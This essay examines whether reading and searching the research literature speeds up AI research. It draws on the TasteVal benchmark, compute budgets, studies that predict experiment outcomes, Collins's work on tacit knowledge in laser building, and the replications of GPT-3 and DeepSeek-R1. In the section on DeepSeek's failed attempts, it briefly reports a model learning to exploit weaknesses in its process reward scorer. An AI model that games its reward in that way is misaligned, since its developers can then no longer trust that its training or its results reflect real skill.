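People enter the speedrun with whatever they already know, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) paid people to read before attempting the tasks in *TasteVal*. *TasteVal* tests experimental research taste, which is skill at designing experiments and interpreting their results. Its eight tasks include choosing training text, pretraining language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

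The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Given only a general summary of the problem, each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. They then had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, to use within 120 hours.

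The experts and the AI models under test described their experiments in words instead of writing code, and the same coding agent carried out every experiment and reported the results. This was meant to keep programming skill from being mistaken for good judgement. Experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments, while the models could search the web.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. For a given score q it is

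compute multiplier = hours of computing the best expert needed to reach q / hours the model needed to reach q

with q set at the lower of the two final scores. If the best expert finishes on a score after 40 hours and a model passes that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. For models far from human level, Jaffe and Sherburn go through intermediate comparisons with other models.

The test covered 20 models, with six runs on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved more slowly. Opus 5.5 mostly reached the experts' level sooner, and it ended only 1.14 times as far above a weak starting solution as the best expert did.

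For the question of reuse, the more useful result is how new the submissions were. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with new settings | 20% | Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 |
| Composed | A new combination of components, each used essentially as published | 72% | Most submissions from runs at 0.5 or above |
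| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | 8% | Rare before GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Invented | Has at least one structural component that isn't in the literature | None | None |

The labels for the models cover 540 final submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including rejected and failed ones, and found no inventions in them either. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) similarly reports that agents restricted to new ideas failed to beat the baseline.

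Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with no solution online, where copying the answer to a similar problem would not score well. Nearly three quarters of the experts' submissions were still new combinations of published parts. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the early speedrun, because the experts couldn't improve just by catching up with known solutions. Knowing many techniques apparently helped them more than finding any single paper would have.

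The absence of inventions is weaker evidence. Forty hours on a single chip leaves little time for an idea that may take weeks to work. There were also only about two dozen expert submissions, so the 8% in the Modified class amounts to two. An AI model assigned the labels by searching the web for precedents, and with enough searching it could probably find one for most ideas.

TasteVal also can't show how much the experts' reading helped, because all of them did a literature review and there is no group without one to compare them with. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours on their tasks. If that figure leaves out the preparation, reading took between 6% and 19% of their total time. The researchers thought that much reading was worth paying for, but it may have been too much or too little.

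One variant comes a little closer to testing the value of search. Jaffe and Sherburn required a model, Opus 5.0, to produce 200,000 tokens of thought and other output before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. In this version the model searched the literature much more widely. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, and each run cost 53% more.

The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, or no gain. The model also changed its behaviour in other ways. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, and it listed conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Either change could account for an improvement. The compute multiplier also counts only the time the chip is busy, so it leaves out time spent reading.

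### Remembering, searching and trying again

Most advances in both the speedrun and TasteVal reused published work. But people can reuse a technique without looking it up. The experts in TasteVal had research experience directly related to their tasks, so they must have already known many of the components they combined. If so, faster search would have changed little for them. It might help more when someone is new to the field, or when an expert needs a technique from a neighbouring field.

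Language models can also reuse published ideas from memory, so we can infer little about search from a high rate of reuse. METR started some of its agents from a November 2024 speedrun record and found that they had already learned what came next. Two models could name specific later records when asked, and one wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR left these runs out of its main results.

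Reuse might not depend on search for a second reason. If a researcher doesn't know about a published technique, working it out again may be cheaper than finding it. In the speedrun, a run of 1.43 minutes on eight H100s costs about 50 cents at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for each chip. Forty repeats, enough to tell a small gain from noise, cost less than $20. METR values a researcher's time at $150 an hour, so a search lasting more than eight minutes costs more than those forty runs.

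This leaves out the time it takes to think of the idea and write the code. Later in the contest, a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A list of good candidates from the literature could still save days, even though checking each one takes minutes. The six records from METR's interviews show no sign that this happened, but six records from two people are too few to draw a conclusion.

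Cheap tests are also possible only with small models. METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it is clear how a new pretraining method affects a leading model.

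## Can reading save experiments when computing power is scarce?

A speedrun experiment costs cents, but at a lab that trains leading models, a single test can tie up thousands of chips that other researchers also want. Suppose the lab can run 100 experiments a month and its researchers already have 300 worth trying. If a better search tool finds another 100 in the literature, the lab still runs 100 that month, and the queue gets longer.

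This is the best argument that literature review isn't a bottleneck. It holds even if the literature is full of good ideas, as long as the ideas a review finds are no better on average than those already waiting to be tested.

### What researchers say about compute

In March 2024, Forethought asked its five interviewees, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. One said compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of experiments.

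The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast in a scenario with 900 times as much thinking, which includes reading. If all that thinking only doubles the pace, faster reading can contribute very little. It could contribute much more if the speedup is closer to 20-fold.

They also disagreed about how much better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project. Two put the speed-up at 10 to 15%, while two others guessed at least twofold and perhaps four- or fivefold. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose, and that past experiments are a limited guide to future ones. Another suggested that AI models could review the entire research literature, which no person can do. These are guesses about an imaginary company, from five people the interviewers already had contact with.

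A larger set of interviews had similar results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former staff of leading AI companies. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. One lab researcher also called human time "a very key constraint on progress". But these answers were about what might stop AI from automating AI research, so they don't rule out a benefit from better reading.

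Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that ideas were easy to produce but that it was hard to tell bad ones from good ones. If those two are right, a tool that only supplies more ideas is of little use, but one that finds evidence against bad ideas could be valuable.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on the same subject in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), lists compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, alongside tasks that AI can't yet do and a shortage of real-world data. The participants reached no consensus on whether progress would speed up or level off. Toner and colleagues expect compute to matter a lot if AI research becomes highly automated, because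 an organisation with more chips could run more copies of its automated researchers.

Compute is clearly a serious limit, then. But the argument about the queue holds only if good experiments are already waiting for chips, and only the one Forethought interviewee says directly that they are.

### How much compute goes on experiments

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has estimated how companies divide their spending. A final training run produces the model that a company releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare the cost of these runs with everything the company spends on compute for research and development:

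| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, start from documents they published when they went public. OpenAI's are less certain because Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It also doubled a reported $1 billion for research compute, assuming that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs too. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

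The remaining 90% includes experiments, but also making synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computing, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Even so, the potential savings are large. If OpenAI could have avoided a tenth of its 2024 research spending outside final training runs, it would have freed about $450 million, nearly as much as all those runs cost. Its budget has since grown, and Epoch AI puts its compute commitment for 2026, which includes serving users, at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. The queue of experiments may not have become shorter, though, because coding agents also let researchers prepare experiments faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually devote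 35% of its compute to research experiments, but this depends on a scenario of very rapid automation.

The differences between companies are a rough test of whether knowing other people's results saves compute. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the leaders can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Without MiniMax's video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, the share for final runs falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Even a clear pattern would be weak evidence about papers in particular, because a company can learn a lot by training on the output of a competitor's model.

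### Why a shortage can make reading worth more

Reading can rule ideas out as well as add them, which the argument about the queue doesn't account for. Ruling ideas out saves compute, just as it saved research cycles in the earlier calculation. If a search removes a quarter of the queue, and everything it removes would have failed, the lab gets a third more successes from the same chips. Without reading, the lab would need a third more compute to get as many, so reading acts as a compute multiplier of 1.33.

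This benefit depends on compute being scarce. A lab with idle chips could test everything, so reports of failed ideas would save it little. When a lab has a backlog of experiments, extra ideas are nearly worthless, but weeding out bad ones is valuable because each experiment the lab avoids makes room for another.

Expensive experiments also justify more reading. At the $2.50 per chip-hour and $150 per researcher-hour used earlier for the speedrun, an experiment that takes 1,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for 1,000 hours, or the equivalent) costs as much as nearly 17 hours of a researcher's time. If a researcher spent two working days looking for a reason not to run it and found one, the lab would still save a little money.

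### Twenty experiments and one wrong report

Reports of failure can be mistaken, so a lab that skips experiments because of them may miss good ideas. Suppose a lab has twenty methods to test, each needing 1,000 GPU-hours. It finds reports that five of them failed and drops those five, saving 5,000 of the 20,000 GPU-hours. But one of the reports is wrong, perhaps because of a bug in the testers' code, so the lab has discarded a method that may have worked.

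Whether the search was worthwhile depends on how the lab uses the hours it saves. Suppose that three of the remaining fifteen methods work, or one in five, and that the rest of the queue is about as good. The lab can use the 5,000 hours to test five more ideas and can expect one of them to work. If the discarded method also had a one-in-five chance, discarding it loses 0.2 successes on average, which is less than the one success the lab can expect from the new tests.

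In the worst case, the discarded method would certainly have worked. The lab then loses one success and can expect to gain one, so the search brings no net benefit on average. The lab could even end up worse off if successes differ a lot in value. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, meaning a few are worth far more than all the others. One wrong report about one of those few could lose the lab more value than it gains from many correct reports.

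The lab could protect itself by treating the reports as warnings and giving each of the five methods a quick test of 100 GPU-hours. If the tests confirm four failures and show that the fifth report was wrong, the lab then runs the fifth method in full. The total is 16,500 GPU-hours, so the lab still saves 17.5% and doesn't lose the method. This assumes that a small test reliably predicts the result of a full run, which is often uncertain.

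### Predicting which idea will win

Most ideas in a real queue are new, so nobody has reported whether they work. A researcher has to predict the result from related work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well a language model can do this. (The first author isn't the Wen who led the optimizer comparison.)

Each question in the test describes a research goal and two methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The descriptions leave out the results, and the task is to say which method did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The test set has 1,585 pairs, and at least one method in each pair was published after the model's training data ended.

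The system searches for papers before it answers. It can't look up the comparison itself, since at least one method is new, so it looks for studies of the method's components and for findings that might apply. For each query it fetches 15 papers, all from before June 2024. A language model summarizes each paper in relation to the query and filters out the irrelevant ones. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs then predicts which method performs better.

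The system was right 77% of the time. The researchers also took 45 pairs from language processing and asked five experts about each. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of these pairs, about the same as chance, while the system was right on 64.4%. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the human score to 60.0%, two pairs behind the system. The experts took an average of nine minutes per answer, far less than a researcher would take before committing a large amount of compute.

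Wen, Si and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs in which one method was a new, unpublished way of prompting a language model. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

The evidence on what search contributed is mixed. On 600 of the test pairs, GPT-4.1 without the special training scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. (Scores can fall below 50% because an answer counts as wrong if it changes when the order of the two methods is swapped.) The abstracts apparently lowered the score by biasing the model towards older ideas. Because this comparison used the model without the special training, we can't tell from it how much of the 77% depends on search.

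Training on past results helped more, raising accuracy from about 52% to 77%. This is also learning from earlier work, but it happens once, in advance, so it is more like the experience of a well-read expert than a literature search before each project.

A lab could use such a system to run only the predicted winner of each pair. This would halve its compute and keep the better method 77% of the time, or about 64% if the result for unpublished ideas holds up. But the better of two methods may not improve on what the lab already has. Published papers also leave out many failures, so the test pairs may not resemble the experiments a lab is considering.

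*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea by training much smaller models, with 8 billion weights, to make the same kind of choice. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) instead asked five recent models to predict the score a proposed change would produce, given the task, the current code and its score. The researchers collected 288 proposals for eight old data-science competitions and could use 269 of them.

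The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea it ranked highest from a large set would yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea. The researchers had asked for half of the proposals to make the score worse, so the direction may have been easier to guess than in a real queue, where every idea is meant to help. They conclude that predictions can help decide what to run first but can't replace experiments.

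None of these models had records of earlier experiments on the task. A lab can therefore get a fairly good guess without a search tool, and the tool has to improve on that guess.

### What records of past experiments add

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured that improvement in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026). They collected 2,653 records of experiments that had used about 172,000 GPU-hours across nine research setups. Each record describes a change to a standard recipe and how much it helped or hurt. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of other changes, with and without access to the records.

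They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the changes in the right order and about 0 if its order is random. Records from the same setup raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. Across five pretraining setups, records from other setups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. When the model had to choose three of sixteen experiments, records from either source more than halved the gain it lost by missing the best candidate, although records from other setups made no improvement in one of the five pretraining setups.

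They also ran a trial in which the model chose 24 experiments over several rounds. The best gain it found was 15.8% higher when it started with records from the same setup and 11.6% higher with records from other setups. Records from the same setup helped much more than extra reasoning. Raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its rank correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

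This is the most direct evidence that knowing past results can partly make up for a shortage of compute. But the records are much better than the typical research literature. They share a format, measure each change against a known starting point, and include changes that made results worse. A researcher reading papers has to piece this information together, and much of it may be missing.

Producing the records also takes computing power. The 480 records from the setup used in the trial took 8,572 GPU-hours, or about 18 each. At that rate, 24 runs would take only about 430, so it isn't worth producing hundreds of records just to choose 24 experiments better. The records are worth having if somebody else has already run the experiments behind them, or if they will inform many later choices. Published results likewise give a lab information from experiments it didn't have to run.

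Records from other setups can also mislead. One setup, Nanochat, already used the Muon optimizer in its standard recipe. A simple statistical method that looked up similar past changes predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the model, because such changes had mostly helped in the other setups, but the variant made the model worse. Without any records, Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse the model would get, presumably because it took into account what the recipe already contained.

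### Why results from small models may not carry over

The five pretraining setups in that study used models with 100 to 190 million weights, far smaller than any leading commercial model. Some methods fail on small models but work on large ones. One of Forethought's interviewees cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A likely reason is that the method rewards good answers, and a very weak model gives too few to learn from.

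A technique that helps small models may also do less for larger ones. It may correct a weakness that larger models don't have, and even a real gain can shrink with size, as the new optimizers' advantage over AdamW did. A published success may therefore be worth much less to a leading lab than to the people who reported it.

Small experiments are still informative. The interviewees described them as standard practice in training models, and one suggested looking for the smallest scale at which a result is useful. They disagreed about how much running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would further speed up the experimental part of a project. One estimated a 5% speedup, and another thought it would be tenfold.

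Dropping an idea because of a report is riskier when the report comes from a model of a different scale. In the twenty-experiment case, suppose that the five reports come from small models and that two of the methods would work at full size. By dropping all five, the lab loses two successes, and the five experiments it runs instead need a 40% success rate to make up for them. If only one in five of those experiments succeeds, the lab would do better to ignore the reports. Moving the five methods to the back of the queue would be safer than deleting them, but a lab with a permanent backlog may never get to them.

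Published results are also probably most plentiful where they save the least compute. Most academic groups can't afford to train very large models, so they mainly report small experiments. The interviewees said that coding time usually limits such experiments, so a published result that makes one unnecessary mostly saves labour. Avoiding failed full-size runs would save the most compute, but few groups outside the leading labs can carry out runs that large. A lab planning them can use the public literature mainly to choose which few ideas to test.

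## Is the knowledge that matters written down?

A search tool can find only what someone has written down. If the knowledge that makes a method work stays in people's heads or a company's private files, a researcher with perfect search could still spend months rediscovering it.

Some of the knowledge missing from the literature is tacit, meaning skill that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. Papers also omit details, such as a learning rate. Companies keep other results secret, and the leading AI labs publish less than they used to. Researchers drop many failed ideas without telling anyone. Better search can often recover an omitted detail from another source, but it cannot recover results that companies keep secret.

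### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science is about physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later interviewed people at five more in North America.

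Collins met nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. The teacher also had to have built the laser. Collins twice heard of people who tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

In a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the articles lacked. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. People with only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, so their wire was too long and the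 laser didn't work.

Laboratories with working lasers couldn't always have warned them, because they didn't know everything their own success depended on. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British team found the shape impossible to make. Another filed it roughly from templates, and an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 here.

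Some physicists also withheld information on purpose. One said he told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Another, at the Canadian laboratory, said an article always proves you have done something but never gives enough information for anyone else to do it.

A better index of who was doing what would have made little difference to the British laboratories working on the laser. Many of them didn't know of each other's work on it until Collins interviewed them, and they arranged no new contacts after finding out. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and it didn't follow this up either. Collins mainly blames competition.

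He concedes that he chose a field unusually suited to his argument because it was new and experimental. Better writing could also help. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the people who had written it.

### What changes when the product is code

Sharing code avoids much of the laser builders' problem, because the code contains every setting, including those whose importance nobody noticed. A default value in a library might matter as the short wire did, and anyone who runs the same code with the same library gets it automatically.

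A paper's code usually doesn't explain why the researchers chose their settings, what else they tried or how to recognise a training run that is going wrong. Many papers come without code, though a reader may still be able to find the missing details in the code of related papers.

In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built and tested an AI system that reads a paper and writes code to reproduce it. They based its design on Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what writers leave out because they assume readers know the earlier work. Somatic knowledge comes from practice, and the system looks for it by running its code and checking what goes wrong. Collective knowledge is the shared habits of a field, such as the usual way to prepare data.

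The test used 40 recent papers on recommendation systems, time series and graphs. For each result the researchers calculated

performance gap = |official score − reproduced score| / the larger of the two scores

so that a perfect reproduction has a gap of 0 and code that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. The average gap was 10.0%, against 34.7% for the best earlier system, which also drew on code from cited papers. They then removed one part of their system at a time:

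| Version of the system | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without working out which parts of related code to reuse or adapt | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without lessons drawn from many similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and debugging the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the code mattered most, which fits the view that people learn engineering by doing it, though part of that effect may come from fixing code that wouldn't run at all. Choosing the right papers, which is literature review, mattered almost as much. Li and colleagues write that tacit knowledge, not information retrieval, holds back automated reproduction, but their results suggest that good retrieval is a large part of recovering that knowledge. In recommendation and time series, over 70% of the system's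 first draft of the code came from related papers, directly or with changes.

The system had to do more than read to learn lessons from similar papers. It tried to reproduce a training set of 191 papers and kept the patterns that recurred and helped. An experienced engineer learns a field's habits in much the same way.

Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as whatever a system can't determine from the paper but can determine with related code, test runs and the wider field's implementations, so their study can't show how much knowledge the system fails to recover even with those sources. Collins's idea of collective knowledge is also harder to capture. According to Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book, Collins locates this knowledge in society, and individuals draw on it by taking part.

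### How long it took to reproduce GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. Other groups had a detailed paper but neither the code nor the model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series Ben Cottier wrote for Rethink Priorities in late 2022, is about how they caught up and covers nine models.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. By Cottier's criteria, the first successful copy of GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared after 23 months. He concluded that compute was the main obstacle, followed by engineering talent, and that knowledge of the algorithms was not a significant bottleneck because most of it became public. He estimated that compute for a typical project of this kind cost about 16 times as much as labour, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times.

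His estimates also suggest roughly what engineering skill is worth. With a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the talent and hardware to reproduce GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of large models could do it, because they could afford more failed runs and less efficient training. So a group without the top labs' know-how would need about five times the money. Part of the difference is that the top labs get chips more cheaply, and the uncertainty ranges for the two budgets overlap.

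The 23 months are a poor measure of how hard the work was. Cottier estimated that the OPT project itself took 78 days, so most of the delay came before Meta started. He thought DeepMind and Google were held back by not appreciating how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. He ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that sped others up most, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source training tools. These companies certainly knew about the GPT-3 paper, and faster search wouldn't have settled whether they should spend millions of dollars on its main idea.

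Publication still mattered. Cottier's guess, published by Rethink Priorities, is that without the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, it would have taken another six months (90% interval 1 to 18) for anyone else to make the same discoveries. According to his companion post, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, most groups before OPT did incremental research, making a small change to a known method and training their own model, rather than trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

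OPT may not have fully replicated GPT-3 either. Readers told Cottier that people who used OPT found it much worse than GPT-3, despite similar scores on some benchmarks. He replied that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. If he was right, public information and plenty of compute weren't enough to replicate GPT-3 even after two years.

### The first hundred days after DeepSeek-R1

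The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1 in January 2025, and other groups soon matched parts of it. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards good answers. The company released the model and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it did not release its training data or exact training settings.

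Many groups avoided the need for these by training smaller models on R1's reasoning. They gave R1 a large collection of problems and kept mostly the answers that passed a check. DeepSeek had done the same, and its model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition math problems. By May, an outside project called AM had reached 72.7% from the same starting model, and another, Light-R1, had reached 73.0% from a closely related one.

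Some of the scores Zhang and colleagues collected may be too high, because only two of the projects reported properly checking their training data for test problems. But the method is important here because other models could learn R1's way of reasoning from examples, without anyone having to put it into words. The laser builders had no comparable way to transfer knowledge, and a tool that searches only papers would miss this one.

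Copying the reinforcement learning was harder. *DAPO* (2025) was published about eight weeks after R1 by a team with members at Tsinghua University and ByteDance. It says that DeepSeek's report concealed key details and that other researchers were still struggling to reproduce the results. The team worked out four techniques that made the training succeed. Its model scored 50% on AIME 2024, more than the comparable DeepSeek model, after half as many training steps. The team released its code and data, so the next group didn't have to repeat the work.

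So a capable team needed weeks to work out the missing details, whereas GPT-3 had taken others much longer to reproduce. This comparison overstates the benefit of open reporting, because these models were much smaller than GPT-3 and more groups had suitable hardware by 2025. The DAPO team also seems to have filled the gaps by experiment, and a literature search in February 2025 couldn't have found unpublished techniques.

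### Failures that nobody wrote up

DeepSeek's report is also unusual in having a section on unsuccessful attempts. One attempt used a process reward model, which scores each step of the model's reasoning rather than only the final answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects developed, gives DeepSeek's reasons for dropping it. Single steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether they are correct. The model also learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring, and keeping the scorer up to date would have complicated the training.

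The other attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and pursues the promising ones. It worked very well for the Go program AlphaGo, but text allows far more continuations than a board game has moves. The search also needs a second model to judge which continuations are promising, and DeepSeek found that model hard to train.

A lab considering either method could save a lot of compute by reading this. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that process reward models help to rank finished answers and guide searches, but that in DeepSeek's large-scale training the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. A summary that kept only the word "unsuccessful" would mislead a lab that wanted to use them for a different purpose.

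Researchers have few reasons to publish failures. Reviewers and readers prefer methods that improve on what exists, and a company that reports a dead end saves its competitors the cost of exploring it. Writing the report also costs money. Suppose an experiment uses 1,000 GPU-hours, or $2,500 at the price used earlier, and four other labs would otherwise repeat it. A report would save those labs $10,000 in total. A full paper that took two weeks to write would cost about $12,000 at $150 an hour, and the lab that wrote it would get none of the savings. A one-hour note in a public log would cost $150, so it makes sense to record small failures in short notes and keep full papers for expensive ones.

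Since 2020, the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops, held alongside major machine-learning conferences, have invited papers about promising ideas that didn't work as expected. They give academics a better reason to write up failures, but a researcher still has to find a failure interesting enough to write a paper about, which rules out most of the small ones.

It is very hard to tell from the literature how much failed work machine-learning researchers duplicate, because two teams that privately fail at the same thing leave no public record to compare. Estimating the amount would require labs' experiment logs, or a survey asking researchers how often they later learned that someone had already tried their idea. Without such an estimate, it is plausible either that the waste is enormous or that word of mouth prevents most of it.

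### How much a reported failure proves

A method can fail because it is bad or because the people testing it chose poor settings. Retuning the learning rate alone greatly sped up AdamW, so a good method with a poor setting could easily look useless.

The effect on a reader's judgement can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Let p be the chance that a method works before anyone tests it, and d the chance that the test would reveal this if it does. If a useless method always fails the test, then after a failure

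chance that it works = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of working. If the testers tuned it carefully, so that d is 90%, a failure lowers that chance to about 2%, and a lab can safely move on. If they tried only one learning rate and d is 50%, the chance is still 11%, so the reported failure makes the idea less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

Several weak reports of failure can together justify dropping an idea, even when no single report would. After three independent failures with d at 50%, the chance that the method works is about 3%. This is a good argument for literature synthesis, but the reports have to be independent. If all three teams copied the same bad setting from one paper, as happened with AdamW's baseline, their reports provide little more evidence than one. A useful tool would therefore collect the settings each team tried as well as its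 conclusion.

The history of the laser includes both kinds of mistake. Its inventors went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle couldn't work. Later, a British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to operate and gave up. If they had published a report saying that the design didn't work, it would have been honest but wrong.

### Know-how outside the papers

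Much practical knowledge about machine learning is written down outside papers. Along with the paper on Meta's model, *OPT* (Susan Zhang, Stephen Roller and colleagues, 2022), the developers published a logbook of the infrastructure problems they faced. A conventional paper has little room for these details, but someone training a large model for the first time would want to know them. The public records of the NanoGPT speedrun serve a similar purpose.

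Discussion threads also contain judgements that papers leave out. Readers who told Cottier that OPT was worse than its scores suggested drew on conversations, blogs, Reddit and Twitter. In threads attached to public code, users report which library versions conflict and which settings make training collapse. Researchers once had to know where to look for such remarks, or have a colleague who did. Language models can now read a long thread or a whole codebase and pick out the relevant part, so the contrast between published literature and unwritten engineering skill is less sharp than it was.

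These sources also have drawbacks. Forum remarks are unchecked and may describe software that has since changed. Much useful discussion takes place in private chat groups. Some skill has to come from practice, as Li and colleagues found when they stopped their system from running its code.

People inside the large labs may gain the most from better search. A lab can give a search tool its own code, discussions and logs of failed runs, including everything it hides from competitors. These records also describe the lab's own training setup, and Wang and colleagues found that records of this kind improved predictions most. Their value depends on whether busy engineers write down why they abandoned something.

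## Do AI agents make faster progress when they are given the relevant papers?

Researchers can test whether having the relevant papers helps an AI agent by giving one copy of the agent access to a library containing them, leaving an identical copy without it, and comparing how far each one gets. The same test wouldn't work on a single person, who would remember the first attempt at the project during the second.

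The answer for agents won't fully apply to people, because agents write code much faster and their models learned a large part of the literature in training. But agents do a growing share of the work inside AI labs, so whether they need access to papers matters in its own right.

### What a fair comparison requires

Both copies of the agent need the same model, instructions and budget of time, computing power and tokens, so that only their access to the literature differs. Each copy also needs several runs, because an agent can get quite different results on the same task. Reading time has to count against the budget, or a tool that takes an hour to suggest each experiment would look as good as one that takes a second.

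Cutting an agent off from the internet doesn't remove what its model learned from papers in training. An agent that can search the whole web, on the other hand, may have an advantage because it might find a published solution to the exact problem it is working on.

*PACE* (2026) shows one way to handle leaked solutions when studying an agent that proves mathematical theorems. It runs the same agent with no web access, with a frozen collection of older abstracts, and with the live web. The frozen collection improved all three of the study's measures. The live web produced the highest scores, but its pages could include the published proofs.

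This is decent evidence that reading helps an agent do mathematics. Machine learning may well be different, because a known lemma can complete a proof at once, but an agent has to run an experiment to find out whether a known training technique works in a given codebase.

### Hints for breaking old records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from the early history of the NanoGPT speedrun, the public race to train a small language model. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the code behind one record and tries to match the next record. Some agents received no help, while others received pseudocode (an outline of the new program in something close to code), a plain-text description, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these.

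The hints all described the right change, so the benchmark skips the search and tests only what an agent can do with a perfect result. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record took ten minutes and the new one took eight, an agent that gets down to nine minutes recovers half.

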